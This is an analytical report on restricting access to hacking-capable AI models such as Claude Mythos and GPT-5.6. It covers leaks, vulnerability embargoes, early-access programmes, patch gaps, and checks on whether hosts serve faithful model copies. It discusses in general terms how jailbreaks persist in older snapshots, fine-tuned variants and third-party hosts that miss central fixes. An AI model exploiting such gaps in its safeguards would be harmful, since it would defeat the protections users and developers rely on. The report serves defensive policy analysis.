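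David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Wide access does make leaks more likely, but no report attributes this one to a partner. The group got in through a vendor, which would not be included in a count of the 50 approved organisations. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. That is more plausible given how easily hobbyists got in, but there is no direct evidence for it.

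There had already been a smaller leak before Mythos launched. Someone had left details of the model in a publicly readable database, which is how Fortune learned that it existed. That leak revealed a product announcement and perhaps some commercial secrets, whereas the forum's members could use the model itself.

A developer can end unauthorised access to a hosted model once it finds the account or system involved, although it can't take back any software flaws the intruders found in the meantime. A leak of the model's weights, however, is permanent. In January 2024, a model named Miqu appeared on a public website. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace where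 a file came from.

Mistral's leak did little obvious harm because the model was not especially dangerous. With a model as good at hacking as Mythos, one employee who leaked the weights could permanently end the restriction. Developers that want to give partners early access therefore have a strong reason to keep the weights on their own servers or those of a few cloud platforms.

### Has AI made embargoes obsolete?

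Many people who handle flaws in open-source software now doubt that secrecy is worth the effort. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), posted to a public security mailing list in late April 2026, describes procedures "bursting at the seams" from new reports at several large projects, which keep flaws private for at most 90 days. Stanley, who coordinates reports for these projects, was tempted to assume that if one researcher had found a flaw with a language model, others could easily do the same, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws.

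Others in the discussion had seen this happen. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended. Kroah-Hartman (2026) was seeing duplicates within the few days it takes to add a fix to the kernel. Willy Tarreau, who also handles the kernel's security reports, was the most specific. In a later exchange with Torvalds, he mentioned up to three reports of one flaw within two days.

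An embargo doesn't protect users if other people can easily find the same flaw. Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now "play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find it. Tarreau had started to release fixes promptly and leave unnecessary details out of the public descriptions. Dirty Frag shows the limits of that approach, because Spengler and SiCk recognised the importance of a fix from the code.

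Torvalds wanted a simple rule that any security flaw found with AI is public. The Linux kernel's documentation now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, though they should not publish the code that triggers it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, he also had a practical objection to private reports: people who write to a private list can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers waste time on duplicates, some of them about flaws they fixed weeks earlier. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, also seemed to agree.

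The evidence for rediscovery is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't establish a rate. "Up to three" describes the worst cases, and the maintainers did not say how many flaws had no duplicates. The people who sent the duplicates were also keeping the secret, so their reports show that an attacker could have found the same flaw, but not that one did. Tarreau thought Torvalds's claim was "only 99.9% true" and wanted an exception for researchers who had found something through unusual effort, but admitted that most researchers believed they had done so.

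jericho.blog uses a test by the security company Aisle to argue that cheap models are making secrets even harder to keep. Aisle gave eight small models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos, and all eight detected it. But Aisle had already isolated the relevant code, as the essay acknowledges. It is much easier to find a flaw on a page somebody hands you than in a whole operating system.

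Another worry is that AI services learn from researchers' questions and reveal the flaws to other users. Kroah-Hartman wrote that this makes the information "totally public". Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted by iTnews, replied that training a new model takes far longer than an embargo of at most 14 days. This is a good answer for the kernel, but a weaker one for projects like Stanley's that may keep a flaw secret for 90 days.

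Dahlman mainly argued that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not equally quick to fix, and that dropping embargoes would not close that gap. Peisach, another participant in the kernel debate, wrote that a flaw anyone could find is still "a needle in a haystack", and feared that immediate disclosure would alert many people who would never have looked for it. Dirty Frag had its own website while one of its flaws still had no fix.

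The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The kernel project still allows short embargoes for flaws that are not already public, but only to let companies test and install the fix. It also wants attack code kept private, even for flaws found with AI. The camps mainly disagree about whether a few days of secrecy are worth the extra work. If an outsider had a 20% chance of exposing a flaw each week, the secret would have an 80% chance of lasting one week and a 0.3% chance of lasting 26, even if nobody inside the embargo leaked it. At that rate, a six-month embargo would almost certainly fail, but giving distributors a week to prepare updates would still be reasonable. If the rate is closer to what Tarreau saw in the worst cases, even a week may not be worth the work.

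So the critics are probably right about long embargoes on open-source code, which anyone can scan with the same tools. Their argument applies less well to processors, whose designs are secret and whose repairs can take several companies months. It also doesn't settle how to handle a jailbreak in a hosted AI model. Outsiders cannot read a new classifier the way SiCk read the Linux fix, but anyone with an account can search for jailbreaks, so a developer should expect others to find the same one. The developer should not need a long embargo if it can make the repair itself. A jailbreak that also works on other developers' models is harder to handle, because the first company to repair its model may alert attackers that the others are still vulnerable.

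## Who gets warning or access first, and who is left out?

In April 2026, Anthropic picked about 50 organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Over the next six months, cyber agencies, central banks and small lenders worried about being left out, and the US government began to vet the first customers for an OpenAI model. By October, any security team with a paid account could apply to use the successors to Claude Mythos Preview.

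### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first group on 7 April and named eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: three cloud providers (AWS, Google and Microsoft), three makers of chips or devices (Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia), three sellers of network or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Members could use the model directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry.

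Members were to find and fix flaws in software that much of the world shares, but the announcement gave no threshold for joining. AWS was slightly more specific about its own route, giving priority to companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people. Maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic programme, Claude for Open Source, but other organisations had no published way to request access.

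Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Split equally, the full $100 million in credits would have given each of the first 50 organisations about $2 million. Anthropic values these credits at its own prices, so they probably cost it much less than $100 million to provide. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

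On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new member organisations in more than fifteen countries. Many came from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The criterion was clearer this time, requiring that an attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The Financial Times obtained a list of their countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces. The countries were all friendly to the United States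 and included Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea.

Anthropic replaced this system of invitations on 6 October with an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Intended for | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | No default limit | Two days |
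| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. The higher tiers also require background checks and evidence of experience. A small testing firm without a well-known accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

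The new rules still favour early Glasswing members. Anthropic is moving all of them to Specialized Access, but it tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for that tier. A power company that joined in June may therefore have more access than an identical one that applies today.

Access also depends on the customer's cloud. Google Cloud and Foundry customers can use all three tiers, but Bedrock customers appear to have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the planned system that stores safety logs in the customer's own cloud. Price has become less of an obstacle, as Anthropic charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2, about two-thirds less than for Mythos Preview.

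### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI launched a verification scheme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), before Glasswing existed. A week after Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that access should depend on objective checks, such as proof of identity, and that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach.

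The difference was smaller than it appears from those numbers. Most of OpenAI's verified users would get existing models that refused fewer security requests. The specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went first to a limited set of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, much as Mythos Preview had.

The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and is open only to approved organisations. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to get Blue. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen security for others, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access. Amazon (2026) says both tiers have been available to eligible Bedrock customers since 11 August.

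### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers, whom it did not name. Quartz reported that there were 20 and that Bedrock was one way to access the models. According to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices had asked for the restriction, the first time the US government had asked a company to limit a model before launch. Axios's source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

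Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said publicly, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But The Information quoted a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", which, if accurate, meant they had a veto. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) described a process in which OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. Critics of the administration's wider approach complained that it had no published criteria and no appeals process, which left room for discrimination between companies.

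The government later allowed a full release after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI widened the preview to customers worldwide, then opened the models to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Amazon gives the same date for general availability on Bedrock, but Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives 13 July.

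Anthropic chose Glasswing members because they could repair widely used software before attackers got similar tools. Nobody has given a comparable reason for choosing OpenAI's 20 partners. Those partners could try the model while officials finished testing it, and everyone else had to wait. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and should not become the default. The harm from a thirteen-day delay was probably small, but it would be much greater if every strong model were restricted this way for months.

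### Who was left out, and what they said

CISA, the US agency that helps banks, power plants and other infrastructure defend themselves, was surprisingly absent from Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, was already using the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not tell whether the losses had slowed the agency down. CISA got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but an official said the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model.

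European agencies waited longer. Politico contacted eight national cyber agencies in April, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that even the BSI could not test the model. A spokesperson for the Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", a comment Gizmodo also reported.

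Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had already tested Mythos Preview and published its findings. The institute employs more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 earlier models, while the EU's AI Office was struggling to hire. Anthropic had practical reasons to work with the institute first. But countries without such a team also need to know whether their banks and hospitals are in danger.

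Some reports of wider access were premature. In early June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. But ENISA was still negotiating, partly over how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The US export order then interrupted the process. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* later confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use. A source said the British institute did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

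European banks complained about competition as well as security. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, argued that European banks needed the model to protect themselves (Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026)).

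JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named at that point, although Cyprus Mail (2026) carried a report that Bank of America had also been testing the model. By mid-May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley also had access. Anthropic reportedly planned to include European banks soon. Because Anthropic kept the June members' names secret, outsiders cannot tell how many it let in.

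Smaller American banks had different problems. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) cited the model's price and a source who said that small banks lacked the processing power to use it. The model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers, so the source may have meant that small banks lacked the staff and systems to check thousands of findings. Even CrowdStrike, a large security company, spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before it started looking for flaws, so a bank with two technicians would have struggled. ICBA, the association of American community banks, approached Glasswing members to raise its members' concerns.

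Hospitals seem to have said little in public, though Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had too few healthcare organisations. Open-source developers were better represented because the Linux Foundation was a launch partner. The foundation welcomed the programme in *Introducing Project Glasswing* as help for overstretched maintainers. But Rusackas wrote in *Project Glasswing and the ASF* that Anthropic's $1.5 million gift to the Apache Software Foundation had "landed with a thud" among open-source developers.

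### Access to a model and warning of a flaw

An organisation with access to Mythos can search its own software for unknown flaws, whereas one with early warning learns about a particular flaw that somebody else has found. An organisation can have one without the other. Many of these complaints equate access with protection, but many small organisations need early warning more.

A community bank, for example, buys most of its software. Dortch (2026) points out in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* that such banks have no developers of their own. If Mythos found a flaw in the bank's payment system, the bank would have to ask the supplier to fix it. The bank would benefit more if the supplier had access to Mythos, fixed the flaw and told the bank when to expect an update. Some community bankers told ProSight that they would rely on industry groups and big banks as "canaries in the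 coal mine". Even UBS, one of Europe's largest banks, was relying on technology partners that were testing the model, according to S&P Global.

Glasswing's original terms made such warnings difficult by requiring members to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said members had asked for this, partly because they feared attackers would target anyone known to have access. Quartz (2026) reported that in mid-May Anthropic began telling members they could share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure practice. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that contracts should never stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. His letter seems to have arrived after Anthropic had started to change the terms, so it probably did not cause the change.

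The new terms allow members to warn others but do not oblige them to. Large American banks were already passing some findings to smaller ones by then, but a small bank has no right to hear about a flaw that a competitor has found. The smaller cloud companies that got no notice of Spectre in 2018 were in a similar position.

Open-source maintainers have often had the reverse experience, receiving warnings but no access. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. Some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, according to an update also titled Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Giving those maintainers the model might help them write patches, but using it only to find more flaws would add to their backlog.

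Regulators and safety institutes need access to judge how capable a model is and whether its developer has exaggerated, because a warning about one flaw isn't enough to establish either. The BSI learned something about how Mythos works from its talks with Anthropic, but it still had to rely on the company's account of the results.

### How small should the first group be?

One argument for a small group is that it is less likely to leak. If each organisation had an illustrative 0.2% chance of leaking each week, a group of 50 would reach an even chance of a leak in about seven weeks, and a group of 200 in less than two. Keeping the group small did not prevent unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a vendor, but a much larger group would have given outsiders more ways in.

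A small group can also protect very many people. If Apple or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. These organisations can write fixes and already have ways to distribute them, so early access to Mythos is much more useful to them than to a company that can only discover that it is in danger. Anthropic had also not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, so a wider launch in April would have relied heavily on every user behaving well.

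A fix from Apple, however, does not fix a hospital's badly configured server or a bank's own ageing software. Attackers can find those weaknesses with other models, and the first group's head start may be short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best defensive tools. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen weeks after Glasswing began. OpenAI called the model competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing attacks, though it did not produce a complete working attack in the company's browser tests. The European think tank CEPS (2026) argues that one company's restraint works only until openly available models catch up.

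Independent checking is another good reason to include more organisations, and it requires only a few extra places. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. The British tests showed the value of outside assessment. They confirmed that Mythos was a large advance over earlier models but could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, a limit that was easy to miss amid the alarm in April.

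On balance, a group of about 50 was reasonable for the first few weeks, while members learned to use the model and fixed the most widely used software. Leaving out CISA and nearly every foreign safety agency was harder to justify, since a handful of government testers would have added little risk of a leak. The case for keeping other defenders out also weakened each month. Anthropic expanded the group after eight weeks and accepted general applications after 26, but it published no timetable in April, so a small bank could not tell whether to wait for access or pay someone else for help.

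### When an early recipient has other interests

The companies best placed to repair shared software are often large businesses with something to gain from early access. Amazon was a launch partner, an investor in Anthropic and a distributor of its models. Google and Microsoft sell AI models that compete with Claude. JPMorgan competes with banks that Anthropic left out.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits went beyond repairing shared software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped one member bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, help that a rival without Mythos did not have. Nagel's worry about unfair competition was therefore more than theoretical, although stopping a single transfer is a small advantage for a large bank.

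Security companies have the most obvious conflict of interest. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can use early access to protect thousands of customers, and they can also advertise it. Cycode, a smaller security company, announced its admission to Anthropic's verification programme on its website. A security company that found a flaw in a competitor's product might be tempted to protect its own customers first and use the delay as a selling point. Nobody has reported a Glasswing member doing this, but the early confidentiality rules would have made it difficult for outsiders to notice.

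Governments also have a conflict of interest. Defense One notes that the same models can help intelligence and military hackers attack other countries' networks. An agency that does this may want some flaws left unfixed. In 2026, the NSA had Mythos about two months before CISA, whose job is purely defensive, and this conflict makes that order look worse. The US government now also helps decide who enters Anthropic's top tier, and it vetted the first users of GPT-5.6.

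The developers are not neutral either. Mike Krieger of Anthropic told Reuters that the company had considered safety and business needs when it priced Mythos. IAPP reported that OpenAI wrote to the European Commission to offer its own new model while Anthropic was under pressure over European access. That competition may have helped Europe, but it also gives a developer a reason to favour recipients who are commercially or politically useful.

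Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would remove most of the companies that can fix widely used software. It would be more practical to publish members' names after a short delay, restrict early use to finding and repairing flaws, and require members to promptly report any flaw in another company's product to that company. Someone other than the developer should check that they do. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work, but Anthropic still runs admissions.

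### Three possible rules for choosing

The simplest rule would be to choose recipients by how many people they can protect. Anthropic's figure of 100 million comes close to this. It sensibly favours companies whose code many others use, but it also favours large countries. A power company that supplied every home in Sweden would serve only about 10 million people. Anthropic applied its estimate to most members, so it could still include such organisations, but applicants could not know when it would make an exception.

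Reach also doesn't measure how much a recipient needs the model. Suppose one software company has 100 million users and a strong security team that would fix 95% of serious flaws without Mythos. Another has 20 million users and a weak team that would fix half. If Mythos let both companies fix every serious flaw, it would add the equivalent of 5 million fully protected users at the first company and 10 million at the second. This hypothetical example shows why a developer should ask how many serious flaws an applicant would leave unfixed without access, as well as how many customers it has.

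A second rule would reserve places for small operators, so that a water company would not have to compete with Microsoft for one. But a place is of little use without people who can act on the results. Anthropic has offered up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop. OpenAI's larger programme covers more of the problem, with $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical support for community banks, utilities, local governments, nonprofits and open-source projects (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months of September 2026, so it is too early to know how much will reach the smallest of them. Some of the places reserved for community banks might be better given to the companies that write their software.

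The third option is a shared service, in which one skilled team uses the model on behalf of many organisations. OpenAI lets approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use its restricted models for their customers, who never get direct access (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Anthropic similarly lets an approved firm examine a customer's systems if the firm's own staff run the model and review everything the customer receives. The firm needs separate permission for each service it offers, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

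A shared service suits small organisations best because it supplies expertise as well as the model, and far fewer people need access. But the provider holds a list of unrepaired flaws in many customers' systems, which would be extremely valuable to a thief. And if only commercial security companies can provide the service, the organisations with the least money may still go without.

Public or charitable services could fill some of that gap. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Patch the Planet, a project run by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. The European Commission plans a secure platform for testing advanced models by the end of 2026, though it would mainly help officials judge the models. A community bank would get more from a service that its industry association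 paid for, provided the service could also report flaws directly to the bank's software suppliers.

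## Why do fixes reach some deployers late or never?

If Mythos finds a flaw in a community bank's payment software and the supplier repairs it, the bank is no safer until it runs the repaired version. The delay between the repair and its installation is called the patch gap. Many people count only the time between the supplier releasing an update and the user installing it. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, pointed to an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when one company has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet added it to theirs. For example, a phone with a faulty chip driver stays vulnerable while its maker tests and repackages the chip company's repair, and the owner can do nothing to speed that up.

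### Project Zero's early notice

Since 2021, Project Zero has given companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, plus 30 days for users to install the fix if it is ready in time. In July 2025, it began a trial to shorten the upstream gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces which company or project received the report, which product has the flaw, and when the 90 days run out, but leaves out technical details and attack code. A phone maker that sees its chip supplier named in an announcement can ask about the problem instead of waiting for the supplier to mention it.

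Attackers can also read Google Project Zero's list. Willis replied that the notice is "an alert, not a blueprint", and that nobody is surprised now that complex software has flaws. This is less reassuring when AI tools can easily search a named product for flaws, but the names on the list are broad. Project Zero was still updating it in November 2026, and recent entries identified the products only as "macOS Frameworks" and "Image Frameworks".

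A notice can prompt a company to prepare, but it cannot make anyone install the fix, and the time to do so can be very short. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reported that attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, software for logging in to servers remotely, within nine hours of the flaw's announcement.

Some companies also get a warning but decide the problem isn't theirs. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) examined how shared hosting providers, which keep many customers' websites on the same servers, respond to such warnings. Most saw a break-in at one customer's site as a minor risk because they were confident it would not spread to their own systems. They regarded actively protecting customers' applications as an optional extra. Even if they are right about their own servers, the customer's site is still open to attack.

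### How many Glasswing flaws have maintainers fixed?

Project Glasswing offers an unusually public record of the first part of this process. Anthropic reports the flaws that its models find in open-source software to the maintainers, and publishes a ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, broke down the 7,349 entries:

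| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Garrity also compared the 217 fixes with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found and called the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair to the maintainers because they had never heard of most of those possible flaws.

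The 4% figure is also too low. Anthropic's own dashboard for the same day lists 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic, while the 4% counts only the 217 entries marked "fixed" in the ledger.

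The choice of count affects the trend even more. VulnCheck's most damaging claim was that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws since early September. But the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 in the same two months, from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded in September.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a "duplicate" in the ledger means that two of the company's own findings turned out to be the same flaw. The rise in duplicates is therefore not a sign, as VulnCheck also took it to be, that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, according to the September review, which is better evidence for Garrity's worry.

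Even 12% is hard to interpret as a repair rate. More than half of the unfixed reports entered the ledger after early September, so many were probably still within the usual 90 days. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some may not describe real flaws and will never be fixed. The dashboard also omits anything that Glasswing members such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. It counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it, so a bank cannot use these numbers to determine whether it is protected.

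Anthropic did not reply to Poireault's request for comment, but it has said elsewhere that the numbers are low because people have to check each finding and cannot keep up with the models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. In May, Anthropic had admitted that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Companies using its Claude Security tool, however, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to their fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers.

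Some maintainers blame late fixes on the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still needed an assessment. In the September ledger, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When so many reports are rated as severe, a maintainer with a day job cannot easily tell which ones are urgent.

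Checking reports more carefully before sending them might help more than searching faster. KIberblick runs its own small scanner and says it verifies every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration. Maintainers have fixed the issues in 80% of its 120 reports. The sample is tiny, and both KIberblick and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, have an interest in the comparison, but the result fits Stenberg's experience.

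### Which copies of a model miss a central fix

Hosted AI models should avoid most of these problems because the developer can update a classifier centrally, but the update can still fail to reach several kinds of copies of a model.

Some deployers miss a fix because they still use an older version of the model, and the developer may retrain only the newest one. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to open-weight models made through AI Ping, a service that routes them to different hosts. Older models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family stayed in use after their successors came out. Li and colleagues suggest that a company that has thoroughly tested its product with one version is reluctant to start again.

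Developers let integrators choose between a fixed version, often called a snapshot, and an alias, a general name that the developer points at whichever version it currently recommends. The alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An integrator that used it got each release's improvements automatically, along with any changes that broke its product. An integrator that stayed on one snapshot would have kept its product stable but missed any safety improvement made by retraining.

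Cloud hosts can also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own service. For one model from the developer Cohere, the gap was about eleven months. The delay gives customers time to move and isn't necessarily dangerous, but somebody has to maintain the old model's safeguards in the meantime.

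When several hosts run their own copies of a model, each has to apply the fix. In Li and colleagues' sample, 23 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. A host may also have stronger safeguards than the developer. Microsoft's Azure filters content by default for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own programming interface (API) does not. A jailbreak might therefore work on only one of the two services, even before anyone fixes it.

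Fine-tuned variants are harder to update. If the software firm has trained a model further on the bank's past conversations, the variant has its own weights, which do not change when the developer retrains the original to refuse a dangerous request. The firm has to repeat its own training on the corrected model and test the result. A classifier that runs outside the model can protect the variant immediately if the host sends the variant's traffic through it.

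People who download a model have to update their own copies, and they can easily miss a fix. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, needed a routine fix before it could call other programs reliably. The fix was to its "chat template", a file that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, advised people to use copies with a template newer than a particular change. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier and did not read that advice would still have the old file.

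A developer's chatbot and API can also differ. Of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both, none disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using. If a chatbot starts to refuse a dangerous request, an outsider cannot assume that products built on the API refuse it too.

### Do hosts serve the same model alike?

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a cheap way to check. The auditor sends the same prompts to a host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two faithful copies seldom give identical answers. The test therefore compares averages. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates:

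distance = (average similarity among the host's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the copies are the same, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To check whether a larger distance is due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the host's model probably differs.

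In simulations with 25 prompts, the test caught a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to four of Meta's Llama models on commercial services, at less than a dollar per check. Of 31 combinations of host and model, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from the original more than a completely different model would have. The test does not identify the cause. A host might have quantized the model (stored its numbers less precisely to save money), added a hidden watermark, or made a mistake in the settings.

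Those results are from the summer of 2024 and are weak evidence about any particular host today, but the problem persists. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it also published a set of tests for companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strangely poor scores, many of them caused by wrong settings for the randomness of answers. Moonshot enforced the right settings on its own service, but that didn't help customers of other hosts. It then found "widespread" differences between its service and other companies'.

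Moonshot's six checks cover the settings, images, long mathematical answers, coding and calls to other programs. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test of calls to other programs replays Moonshot's own prompts to the host and compares the resulting calls with the official ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two large servers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find mistakes before customers do, and it repairs faults in software that many hosts use. This would be a good way to distribute safety fixes too, but none of the six checks tests for them, so a host could pass them all without any protection against jailbreaks.

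Newer research examines deliberate cheating and gradual change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", services that claim to sell access to well-known models, and found that some gave answers statistically different from the official model's. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method for identifying a model's host from the pattern of its answers, which suggests that even legitimate hosts are rarely identical. *Token Arena* (2026) compares hosts with the developer's own service on 1,024 prompts and labels each host faithful, drifted or modified.

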